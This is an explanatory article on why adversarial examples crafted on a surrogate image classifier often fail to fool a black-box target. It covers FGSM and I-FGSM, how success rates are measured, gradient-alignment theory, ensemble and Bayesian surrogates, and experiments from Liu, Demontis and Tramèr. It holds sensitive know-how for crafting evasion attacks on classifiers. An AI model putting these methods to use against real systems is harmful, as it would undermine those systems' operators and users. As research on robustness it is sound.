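# Why adversarial examples often fail to transfer between models, and what Bayesian priors add to black-box attacks

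## Adversarial examples, the black-box attacker and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Sometimes the same altered photograph also fools a second classifier that the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters for security because an outsider usually can't look inside the system they want to attack. The outsider instead crafts the example on a model of their own, called the surrogate model, and hopes that it also fools the target model, but often it doesn't.

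*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to report that adversarial examples transfer between models, and it found that the transfer was partial. Examples crafted on a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fooled that network every time. They fooled a twin network trained on a separate set of digits only 5.9% of the time, and 43% of the time after the researchers amplified the perturbations. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write that paper, explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the term covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the attempt fails. If it covered only successful attempts, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

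### The loss, the input gradient and two attacks

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values) and outputs one label from a fixed set. In a deep neural network, the input passes through a stack of layers, each with its own numerical weights, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The last layer produces a probability for every label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

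Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on examples with known labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$:

$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A network's loss on an image is about 0.1 when it gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

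To train a network, engineers compute how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same method to compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. This gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel value. The sign of each entry shows whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

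$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each value separately. If the loss is approximately linear near $x$, the strongest attack changes every value by the full ε in whichever direction helps the attack.

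Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and his co-authors point out that in a purely linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, FGSM moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the individual changes don't. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so with weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the output moves by about 47. If the changes had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel, and the output would typically move by about 0.1, assuming the weights are all about the same size. Nearly all of the damage therefore comes from matching the signs of the perturbation to the signs of the weights, and an attacker who holds only a surrogate can match only the surrogate's signs.

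Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the gradient a few steps away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated FGSM in small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method, now more often called I-FGSM, starts from $x_0^{adv} = x$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x_t^{adv} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t^{adv}, y)\big) \Big\}$$

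where α is the step size. The clipping operation pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the valid range. Kurakin and his co-authors used steps of one brightness level and a number of steps just sufficient to reach the edge of the budget, which comes to ten steps at ε = 8/255.

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, puts it in place of $y$, and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common variant of I-FGSM that starts from a random point inside the budget.

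### What the attacker knows

Every version of the attack needs $\theta$. An attacker with $\theta$ is in the white-box setting, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). The attacker can then run I-FGSM directly on the target, and it almost always succeeds given enough steps. Analysts study this setting mainly to test systems against the worst possible adversary.

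In the black-box setting, the weights are hidden, so the attacker cannot compute the target's gradient. How much this limits the attacker depends on whether they can query the target, meaning submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) treats black-box attacks with and without queries as separate scenarios, and the difference between them is large.

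An attacker can learn about the target by querying it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who sees only the target's top label for each input, with no probabilities and no training data. The attacker starts with a handful of inputs, gets the target's labels for them, trains a surrogate on those labels, uses the surrogate's derivatives to pick new inputs where its output changes fastest, and repeats the process. The surrogate ends up separating the labels in roughly the same places as the target, which makes transfer more likely. Alternatively, the attacker can skip the surrogate and search by trial and error for an input that the target misclassifies. Either way, the attacker needs to limit queries because they take time and the operator can easily notice a large number of them.

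An attacker who cannot query the target gets no feedback from it. The attacker runs I-FGSM on a surrogate with weights $\theta_S$ and submits the finished image. The attack succeeds only if the example transfers to the target, whose weights $\theta_T$ appear nowhere in the calculation. Further optimisation on the surrogate cannot reveal a failure, because the surrogate's loss may keep rising while the target's barely changes. Goodfellow writes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies somewhat on luck. Kurakin and colleagues write in their competition report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the dataset.

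The label "black box" covers a wide range of attacker access, and Goodfellow asks that papers state exactly what access they allow. Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who has data distributed like the target's training data falls into an intermediate "gray-box" category. In the usual laboratory trial, the surrogate and the target are trained on the same public dataset, so the attacker has more information than the phrase "no access" suggests.

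### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of crafted examples that the target misclassifies. For $N$ test images with correct labels $y_i$ and a target $f_T$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_T(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The choice of images matters as much as the formula. Suppose there are 100 images and the target labels 80 of them correctly before any attack. The attacker crafts 100 examples on a surrogate and the target gets 44 wrong. Calling that 44% would be a mistake if 20 of the 44 are the images that the target got wrong to begin with; an attacker who changed nothing would have scored 20% on the same reckoning. Of the 80 images that the target had labelled correctly, the attack turned 24, and the success rate is 24/80, or 30%.

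A more accurate target might label 90 of the images correctly and then misclassify 27 of those after the attack, so the attack's success rate is again 30%. Counting all errors would give 44 for the first model and 37 for this one, and the first would look more vulnerable to transfer when it is only a worse classifier.

For this reason, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested only on images that all five of its networks classified correctly. It used 100 such images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Images that every network gets right are probably easy to classify, so an attack might do better on ordinary photographs than these results suggest.

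Some measures also exclude examples that failed to fool the surrogate. This makes no difference for I-FGSM when it fools the surrogate every time, but it can raise the measured transfer rate of a weaker attack such as FGSM.

A transfer success rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues concluded that transferable untargeted examples are easy to find, and 61% to 95% of their examples transferred between pairs of networks. But their perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness steps, while a budget of ε = 8/255 allows at most 8. When they kept the size below 2, the examples transferred poorly. Even with the large perturbations, targeted examples crafted on a single model almost never produced the chosen label on another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the best average success rate for untargeted attacks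 was 71.9% at ε = 16/255 and 14.3% at ε = 4/255. This dependence on budget makes results hard to compare across papers, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found no standard framework for such comparisons after reviewing hundreds of works in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

The budget is a convenience for experiments. A small enough change leaves an image's true label the same, so researchers don't have to pay people to label every attacked image. Goodfellow calls the exercise a toy game that is useful for basic research but a poor model of real security problems, where attackers don't have to keep the change small.

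### The gap between surrogate and target

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured transfer failure in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, for 50 steps at ε = 8/255, using 5,000 ImageNet images that the models under test classified correctly. The resulting examples fooled the ResNet-50 100% of the time and ten other networks 27.69% of the time on average.

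The attack's success rate on individual targets ranged from 12.80% for PNASNet to 39.22% for VGG-19. Similarity to the surrogate helped less than one might expect. The rate for ResNet-152, a deeper version of the surrogate, was 29.18%, lower than for VGG-19 and three other networks of quite different design. All of these models do the same task and agree on every clean image in the test. The attack defeats the surrogate completely, but for most images the same perturbation does not make the other models choose a wrong label.

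### Bayes' rule and where attackers put a distribution

I-FGSM treats the surrogate as if it were the target. But the surrogate is only one of many networks that training on the same data could have produced, and the attacker doesn't know which of them is the target. The standard way to handle this uncertainty in probability theory is to put a distribution over the possible networks.

Picture a bag of 100 coins. Ninety are fair, and ten land heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times and gets three heads. Which kind is it? Before the tosses, the probability of a fair coin is 0.9 and of a biased one 0.1; this is the prior. A fair coin gives three heads with probability 0.125 and a biased coin with probability 0.729; this is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines them. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

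$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)\, p(h)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. For the coin, it is 0.61 for fair and 0.39 for biased.

Maximum likelihood picks the hypothesis under which the data are most probable, regardless of the contents of the bag, so the answer is "biased". Maximum a posteriori (MAP) picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior, so the answer is "fair". Both methods discard the other hypothesis, whereas a full Bayesian treatment keeps both and weights each by its posterior. This gives a 66% chance of heads on the next toss, which matches neither kind of coin but is a better basis for a bet than assuming the coin is one or the other.

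For a neural network, the hypothesis is a setting of the weights and the data are the training set. As Li and colleagues explain, ordinary training amounts to maximum likelihood. With a penalty that acts as a prior, such as the common one on large weights, it amounts to MAP. Either way, training produces one network. The Bayesian alternative is a posterior over weights, $p(\theta \mid D)$, from which an attacker can draw many networks and look for a perturbation that increases their average loss. Li and colleagues use this approach to raise the 27.69% average to 91.33%. It assumes that the target resembles a draw from the same distribution, though they concede that the real distribution of target models is unknown and nearly infeasible to estimate.

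An attacker can put a distribution on the surrogate's weights. Other attackers keep the surrogate fixed and put the distribution on the image, so that the example has to work across a range of plausible inputs, or on the perturbation, so that it has to resemble perturbations that worked before. The remaining option is to put a prior on the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker cannot compute but can estimate from queries. The prior, taken for instance from a surrogate's gradient, gives the attacker a first guess to correct with each answer from the target. A good guess should reduce the number of queries needed.

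## Theory: when a perturbation carries over from one model to another

For a small perturbation, calculus predicts how far the target's loss will rise. Write $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the input gradients of the surrogate and the target at the original image $x$. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ, then

$$J(\theta_T, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta_T, x, y) + \delta^\top g_T$$

The last term is an inner product, which multiplies the change in each pixel value by the target's gradient for that value and adds up the results. The surrogate affects this term only through δ, which the attacker chooses using $g_S$.

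Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, follow this through for a budget that limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. (The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can spend most of it on a few pixels.) The best attack on the surrogate then points along $g_S$, and the target's loss rises by

$$\delta^\top g_T = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S^\top g_T}{\|g_S\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g_T\|\cos(g_S, g_T)$$

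A white-box attacker would achieve $\varepsilon\|g_T\|$, so the cosine, or gradient alignment, is the share of the white-box effect that carries over. If the cosine is zero, the attack has no first-order effect on the target. If it is negative, the attack increases the target's confidence in the correct label.

The length of $g_T$ depends only on the target, so a target with a steep loss is easier to fool from any surrogate. When Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, the more heavily regularised version of each type had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across types, because a support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily more vulnerable.

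A rise in the loss doesn't always change the label. The target has a margin $m_T$, the gap between its score for the right label and its best score for a wrong one, and it makes a mistake only when that gap falls below zero. For two classes, Demontis and colleagues use the negative of the margin as the loss, so the same formula gives the fall in the margin. The attack transfers, approximately, when

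$$\varepsilon\,\|g_T\|\cos(g_S, g_T) > m_T$$

An image near the target's decision boundary can satisfy this with poor alignment, while one far from the boundary may survive a well-aligned attack.

### An example with three weights

For example, suppose two linear classifiers each take three inputs, with weights (3, 1, 1) for the surrogate and (0, 1, 1) for the target. The input with the largest weight in the surrogate has no effect on the target's output. A perturbation of Euclidean length 1 that pushes against the correct label along a direction $d$ lowers each model's margin by the inner product of $d$ with that model's weights.

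| Direction of the attack | Fall in the surrogate's margin | Fall in the target's margin |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1), the surrogate's best | 3.32 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1, 1), balanced | 2.89 | 1.15 |
| (0, 1, 1), the target's best | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Suppose both models start with a margin of 1. The best attack on the surrogate fools it easily but only reduces the target's margin to 0.40, so the target stays correct. The balanced attack fools both models. Compared with the first attack, its effect is 13% smaller on the surrogate and nearly twice as large on the target.

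A prior could give an attacker a reason to prefer the balanced direction, which the surrogate alone does not. If the attacker believes that the first weight varies between models and averages 1, while the other two stay at 1, the expected fall in the margin is the inner product of $d$ with the average weights (1, 1, 1). The balanced direction maximises this expected fall.

### Why a sign step needs a different explanation

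Most of the attacks in this literature work under a per-pixel budget, which changes the result in this example. The signs of (3, 1, 1) are (1, 1, 1), so an FGSM step changes each pixel by the same amount. It lowers the surrogate's margin by 5ε and the target's by 2ε. A white-box attack on the target would also lower its margin by 2ε, so the surrogate's oversized first weight doesn't weaken the transferred attack.

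For a linear target in general, a sign step crafted on the surrogate lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon\Big(\sum_j |g_{T,j}| \;-\; 2\sum_{j \in D} |g_{T,j}|\Big)$$

where $D$ is the set of pixel values at which the two gradients have opposite signs. The first sum is the white-box result. Each disagreement costs twice the target's gradient at that point, because the step forgoes a gain and also pushes the wrong way. If the target's weights were (−1, 1, 1), a white-box attack would lower its margin by 3ε and the transferred step by only ε.

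A per-pixel attack might fail on a target that a white-box attack would defeat for two reasons: the surrogate's and target's gradients can disagree in sign, and their losses can curve. The first-order formula uses gradients at the original image $x$, but the later steps of I-FGSM use the surrogate's gradients at points away from $x$. Two networks might therefore agree on every sign at $x$ and disagree by the fifth step. The target's loss can also curve so that a direction that raised it at first no longer does. Experiments are needed to measure how much real networks disagree.

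### Where the alignment comes from

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between them has an average absolute value of about 0.002. If the gradients of two models have a much larger cosine than that, chance does not explain their alignment.

For a perturbation of the image to carry over, the two models' outputs must respond to the image in similar ways, but their internal workings need not be similar. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) rotate a network's internal representation of the image and undo the rotation in the final layer. The modified network computes the same function as the original, so every perturbation of the image affects both equally. If the attacker perturbs the internal representation instead, the share of the effect that carries over is again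 a cosine, this time between the final-layer weights and their rotated version. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, this cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.035.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for a common cause of transfer in the data. They asked whether any two models must share adversarial examples if both are accurate on the same task and each is easy to fool. They proved that under certain conditions a single perturbation fools a whole class of models, but they also constructed a task on which two accurate, easily fooled models share no adversarial examples.

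The proof concerns a perturbation that needs no surrogate at all. In a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the attacker computes the average image of each class and shifts every image towards the average of the other class. The target has the form $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + c$, where φ turns the image into features; in a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. The theorem has two conditions:

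- The weights $w$ must align with the difference between the class averages in feature space. The cosine between them, Δ, must be much larger than the model's error rate.
- The features must roughly preserve the shift. Split the resulting change in the features into $a$ times half the difference between the class averages, plus $b$ times a vector of equal length at right angles to it. Then the average of $-ya$ must be at least $1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}$ times the average of $|b|$.

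If both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the shift has a non-zero probability of fooling the model on an input, which is far weaker than guaranteeing a high attack success rate. The proof also mistakenly takes $1-\Delta$ as the most that $w$ can align with the right-angled vector. By Pythagoras, the limit is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. Correcting this raises the factor in front of $|b|$ from 0.82 to 1.52 at Δ = 0.55, so the second condition should be considerably stricter.

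In an experiment that doesn't depend on the proof, Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, all with at least 98% accuracy. When they shifted the test digits by a Euclidean length of 4, accuracy fell to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional network. The convolutional network misclassified 24% of the shifted digits even though it failed the second condition. The shift was large, with a root-mean-square change of about 36 brightness steps per pixel, and it left a faint trace of another digit in some images.

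For the counterexample, Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels at the centre of each digit, allowing negative pixel values. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product. A linear model can't use them, so it has to rely on the shape of the digit. Before the change, over 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the two kinds of model. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Reversing the relation between the centre pixels' signs fooled the quadratic model, and an ordinary gradient attack on the strokes fooled the linear model. Neither perturbation transferred, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both models. This extends the three-weight example to a feature that one model relies on and the other can't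 use. They leave open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

Their measurements show how a poorly aligned attack can transfer when the perturbation budget is large. Between two fully connected MNIST networks, the surrogate's boundary lay 1.64 from the digit in the adversarial direction on average, and the target's boundary was another 0.32 away. Adversarially training the target widened this gap to 0.63. The perturbations had length 5, which took them well past both boundaries. In a related test with perturbations of the same length, the researchers found an average of 44 mutually orthogonal perturbations that fooled the surrogate, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Orthogonal directions can't all align well with one gradient. Among 44, at least one must have a cosine of 0.15 or less with it. For two convolutional networks, the counts dropped to 15 and 2.

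### Bounds that involve smoothness

The first-order formula is an approximation, and to turn it into a guarantee one has to limit how fast the gradient can change. *TRS* (2021) does this by assuming that both models are smooth: if the input moves by a distance $r$, the gradient changes by at most $\kappa r$. It gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a targeted example transfers, for a Euclidean budget. Let $s$ be the lowest cosine between the two gradients over all inputs and labels. If neither model makes mistakes on clean images and the attack always fools the surrogate, the lower bound becomes

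$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon + c_S + \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2s}}{\varepsilon + c_T}$$

The terms $c_S$ and $c_T$ depend on κ and on how much the attack changes each model's loss relative to the length of its gradient. The bound rises with $s$, as the first-order formula suggests. But it guarantees nothing even when the surrogate and target are the same network, where $s = 1$ and transfer is certain. The term $c_S$ is defined as the largest value of a quantity over all images, plus an allowance for curvature, and $c_T$ as the smallest value of the same quantity, minus the allowance. So $c_S$ is at least as large as $c_T$, and the bound is zero or negative when its denominator is positive.

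The upper bound is more informative. Let $\bar{s}$ be the highest cosine between the gradients, $B$ a limit on their length, $\ell_{\min}$ the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label on a clean image, and $\xi_S$ and $\xi_T$ the two models' average losses on clean data. Then

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_S + \xi_T}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar{s}}{2}}\Big) - \kappa\varepsilon^2}$$

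provided that the denominator is positive, which restricts the result to budgets that are small relative to the loss the attacker has to remove. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because one perturbation can't follow two different gradients at once; the best compromise lies halfway between them. Even orthogonal gradients leave each model at only 45 degrees from that compromise, so the factor in brackets falls from 2 for identical gradients to 1.71 for orthogonal ones. With average losses of 0.1, $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\varepsilon B = 1$ and negligible curvature, the limit on transfer falls from 6.7% to 6.1%.

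Orthogonal gradients therefore offer little protection by themselves. *TRS* explains that two jagged decision boundaries can run arbitrarily close together while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. It also tests ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify jointly. Under a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 0.1, an ensemble trained only for orthogonal gradients classified 0.0% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 93.0% for one also trained for smoothness. The attack was white-box and targeted the whole ensemble, so these results are only indirect evidence about transfer.

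*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) considers the attacker's choice of surrogate and concludes that a smoother surrogate raises the lower bound on transfer. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two seem opposed. Smoothness makes the gradient at one point a better guide to the gradient nearby, so if two models' gradients start out aligned or orthogonal, they stay that way along the attack's path. Smoothness therefore helps both an attacker whose surrogate already resembles the target and a defender who has made the models differ.

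An adversarial example lies in a flat region if further small changes to the image don't undo it. This flatness is different from the smoothness of the model. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound on transfer error that depends on both flatness and the discrepancy between the surrogate and the target. An attacker can look for flat regions on the surrogate but can't measure the discrepancy without access to the target.

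### The analogy with overfitting

Researchers often explain failed transfer by analogy with overfitting. An attacker fits a perturbation to one or more surrogate models and hopes that it works on unseen models, just as an engineer fits weights to training images and hopes that they work on new images. In the three-weight example, the best attack on the surrogate overfits to the surrogate's first weight.

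Demontis and colleagues measure how much the surrogate's loss at the attacked image would vary if the surrogate were retrained on fresh samples of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker has probably found a peak that exists only in one particular surrogate. They expect simpler models to make better surrogates for this reason.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, make the analogy exact. They assume a probability distribution over models, from which both the surrogates and the target come. Let $L_P(x')$ be the average loss on an image $x'$ over the whole distribution, and $L_E(x')$ the average over the attacker's $N$ surrogates. The attacker finds the image $\hat{x}$ within the budget that maximises $L_E$, but would prefer $x^*$, which maximises $L_P$. The transferability error is what the attacker loses by this:

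$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat{x}) = \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*) - L_E(\hat{x})\big] + \big[L_E(\hat{x}) - L_P(\hat{x})\big]$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat{x}$ maximises $L_E$. So the error is at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ on any image, and learning theory has standard tools for bounding such gaps. If the surrogates are independent draws and no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-p$

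$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat{x}) \;\le\; 4\mathcal{R}_N + M\sqrt{\frac{36}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{p}}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how far one image can be tuned to the quirks of individual surrogates. Each surrogate gets a plus or a minus at random, and $\mathcal{R}_N$ is larger when a single image can raise the loss of the plus group while keeping the loss of the minus group low. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues give an upper bound on $\mathcal{R}_N$ that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. They conclude that attackers should use more surrogates, more diverse ones, and simpler ones where overfitting occurs.

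The analogy breaks down because attackers have far fewer models than classifiers have training images. ImageNet supplies more than a million training images, but an attacker often has only one surrogate to which to fit 150,528 pixel values. The error cannot exceed $M$, so the bound is informative only if its right-hand side is below $M$. At 95% confidence, this requires more than 170 surrogates, even with $\mathcal{R}_N$ set to zero. The largest ensemble that Yao and colleagues tried had 18, for which the second term alone is about $3M$. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the bound doesn't cover it unless the loss is capped.

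The surrogates are not independent draws either. They come from similar datasets and a few families of design, so the tenth may add little to the first nine. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57 for most convolutional architectures. The scores run from 0 to 1 and compare how networks respond internally to the same inputs. These networks have a good deal in common, though similarity is not statistical dependence. Yao and colleagues handle dependence with an extra term that grows as the surrogates become more dependent on one another. In their worked example, where a core group of models determines the rest, the term vanishes for large $N$ only if the core grows more slowly than the ensemble. The term also contains the logarithm of the number of settings that a model's weights can take. For a network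 with 25 million 32-bit weights, this logarithm exceeds 500 million, though they note that the true value may be smaller.

Their advice on diversity also needs care, because a higher average loss doesn't always mean that more models are fooled. For squared error, the average loss over models equals the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions, and an attacker wants the total to be high. Suppose the right label is +1 and two models both output −1. Both are wrong, the variance is 0 and the average loss is 4. If they output −3 and +1 instead, the variance is 4 and the average loss is 8, so the attack transfers better by this measure even though it fools only one model. In the experiments that Yao and colleagues ran on small image datasets, the variance was at most about a tenth of the loss, so it had little effect.

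They did find that attacks succeeded more often against a separate ResNet-18 as they added surrogates. But they added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones later, and ResNet-18 is convolutional, so the ensemble also became more like the target as it grew. Gupta and colleagues varied only the number of surrogates. They trained ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed, crafted targeted perturbations on one, three, five or seven of them, and saw no clear effect on transfer to the rest. Their attacks already transferred nearly as well as they worked on the surrogates, which left little room for improvement.

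An attacker can draw any number of surrogates from a posterior over weights. If all the draws lie close to one trained network, they share its architecture and training data, so the number of surrogates, $N$, overstates how much of the range of possible targets they cover.

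## Controlled experiments on why transfer fails

The surrogate and the target usually differ in several ways at once, so a failed transfer alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Researchers have therefore changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the attacker's goal or how the surrogate was trained, and measured the effect on transfer.

### Architecture and the size of the perturbation

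Liu and colleagues found that adversarial examples crafted on one ResNet transferred no better to other ResNets than to networks of different designs. They tested three ResNets of different depths, along with VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, by crafting untargeted examples on each network and trying them on the other four. With large perturbations of about 23 brightness steps, examples from one ResNet fooled the other ResNets 81% of the time on average, and fooled VGG-16 and GoogLeNet 83% of the time.

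Random noise of that size made the five networks misclassify between 14% and 33% of the images. Some of the apparent transfer therefore occurs because a change that large degrades the image.

With perturbations of about 1.3 brightness steps, the examples still fooled the surrogate every time, but only 8% transferred on average. Network design does seem to matter at this size, since examples crafted on a ResNet fooled other ResNets 11.5% of the time and the two non-ResNet networks 4.7% of the time. The large perturbations probably hid this difference because they fooled nearly everything. The test used just 100 images, so the gap is only suggestive.

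The large perturbations also transferred better in one direction than in the other. Examples from ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while examples from GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 61% of the time. Gradient alignment can't explain the difference, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever network is the target. Random noise affected GoogLeNet the most, which suggests that it is easier to fool. With the small perturbations, the two rates were 4% and 6%.

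Liu and colleagues also measured gradient alignment and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, which are very low but well above the roughly 0.002 expected by chance. According to the first-order formula, a transferred perturbation would need to be 25 to 100 times as long as a white-box one to have the same effect. The large perturbations were about 18 times as long as the small ones, which were already long enough to fool the surrogate. Allowing larger perturbations may therefore make up for much of the poor alignment, although the formula is unreliable over such distances.

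Plots for individual images show other ways that transfer can fail. Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's predictions. As the perturbation grew, the prediction changed from correct to incorrect and back more than once, so a longer step in the same direction sometimes undid the attack. For another image, VGG-16 had a small pocket of incorrect predictions inside the region that it labelled correctly. None of the other four networks had such a pocket, so an adversarial example there fools only VGG-16.

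Adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between networks with the same architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) paired normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones of the same architecture and reported weak transfer between them.

### Why a chosen label rarely carries over

Liu and colleagues then kept the networks and the approximate size of the perturbation but switched to targeted attacks. The surrogate nearly always gave the examples the attacker's chosen label, but other networks did so only 0% to 4% of the time. Even with larger perturbations of about 31 brightness steps, the highest rate was 5%.

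An untargeted example only has to leave the region where the target model gives the right label, while a targeted example has to enter the region of one particular label out of the 999 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues mapped these regions on a plane through image space around one photograph, using VGG-16's gradient and a random direction as the axes. The boundaries of the correct region lined up well across the five networks. Further out, the networks assigned different wrong labels, and even the three ResNets disagreed with one another. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so a targeted attack could not reach most labels within it.

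When two of the networks both misclassified an example crafted on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time. This is far more than random guessing among 999 labels would produce, but a few labels were very common. "Jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 7% to 15% of each network's wrong answers. Large perturbations may give many photographs a puzzle-like texture, in which case part of this agreement comes from what the noise looks like.

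When each example was crafted on four networks together, the fifth network, the target, gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, compared with at most 5% when a single surrogate was used. The perturbations were about 31 brightness steps in both cases, so the additional surrogates account for the gain. It is less clear whether their number or their resemblance to the target mattered. When the target was a ResNet, two of the surrogates were also ResNets, and the rates were 38% to 46%. The rates were lower for VGG-16 (24%) and GoogLeNet (11%), which had no close relatives among the surrogates.

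### Simpler surrogates

If failed transfer is a kind of overfitting, a simpler surrogate should give the attacker fewer quirks to overfit to. Demontis and colleagues tested this with their classifiers of handwritten 8s and 9s. For each type of classifier, they used both a more and a less heavily regularised version as surrogates. The simpler neural network, for example, was trained with a penalty on large weights and the complex one without. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated everything ten times with new splits of the data.

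Simpler surrogates transferred better. For all five kinds of surrogate compared, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided if complexity made no difference) was below 0.01. With ten repetitions, the test used can only give a value that low if the simpler surrogate does better in all ten. The advantage was therefore very consistent, though a p-value doesn't show how large it was. The surrogates did almost as well when trained on only a fifth of the data.

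Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment with software that detects malicious Android apps. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but not remove any. Attacks built on simpler surrogates again transferred better, in at least nine of the ten repetitions for each kind of model.

Experiments suggest two reasons why adversarial examples fail to transfer. First, the examples transferred worse from surrogates whose loss varied more when retrained on ten different training sets. Second, pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of black-box to white-box error. But a stronger penalty on complexity can change both the loss surface and the gradients, so these experiments can't show which of them improves transfer.

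The adversarial examples themselves are consistent with the overfitting explanation. Those crafted on complex surrogates needed smaller changes to fool the surrogate, because an uneven loss surface has peaks close to the original image. These peaks resemble the small region where VGG-16 makes errors that other models don't share.

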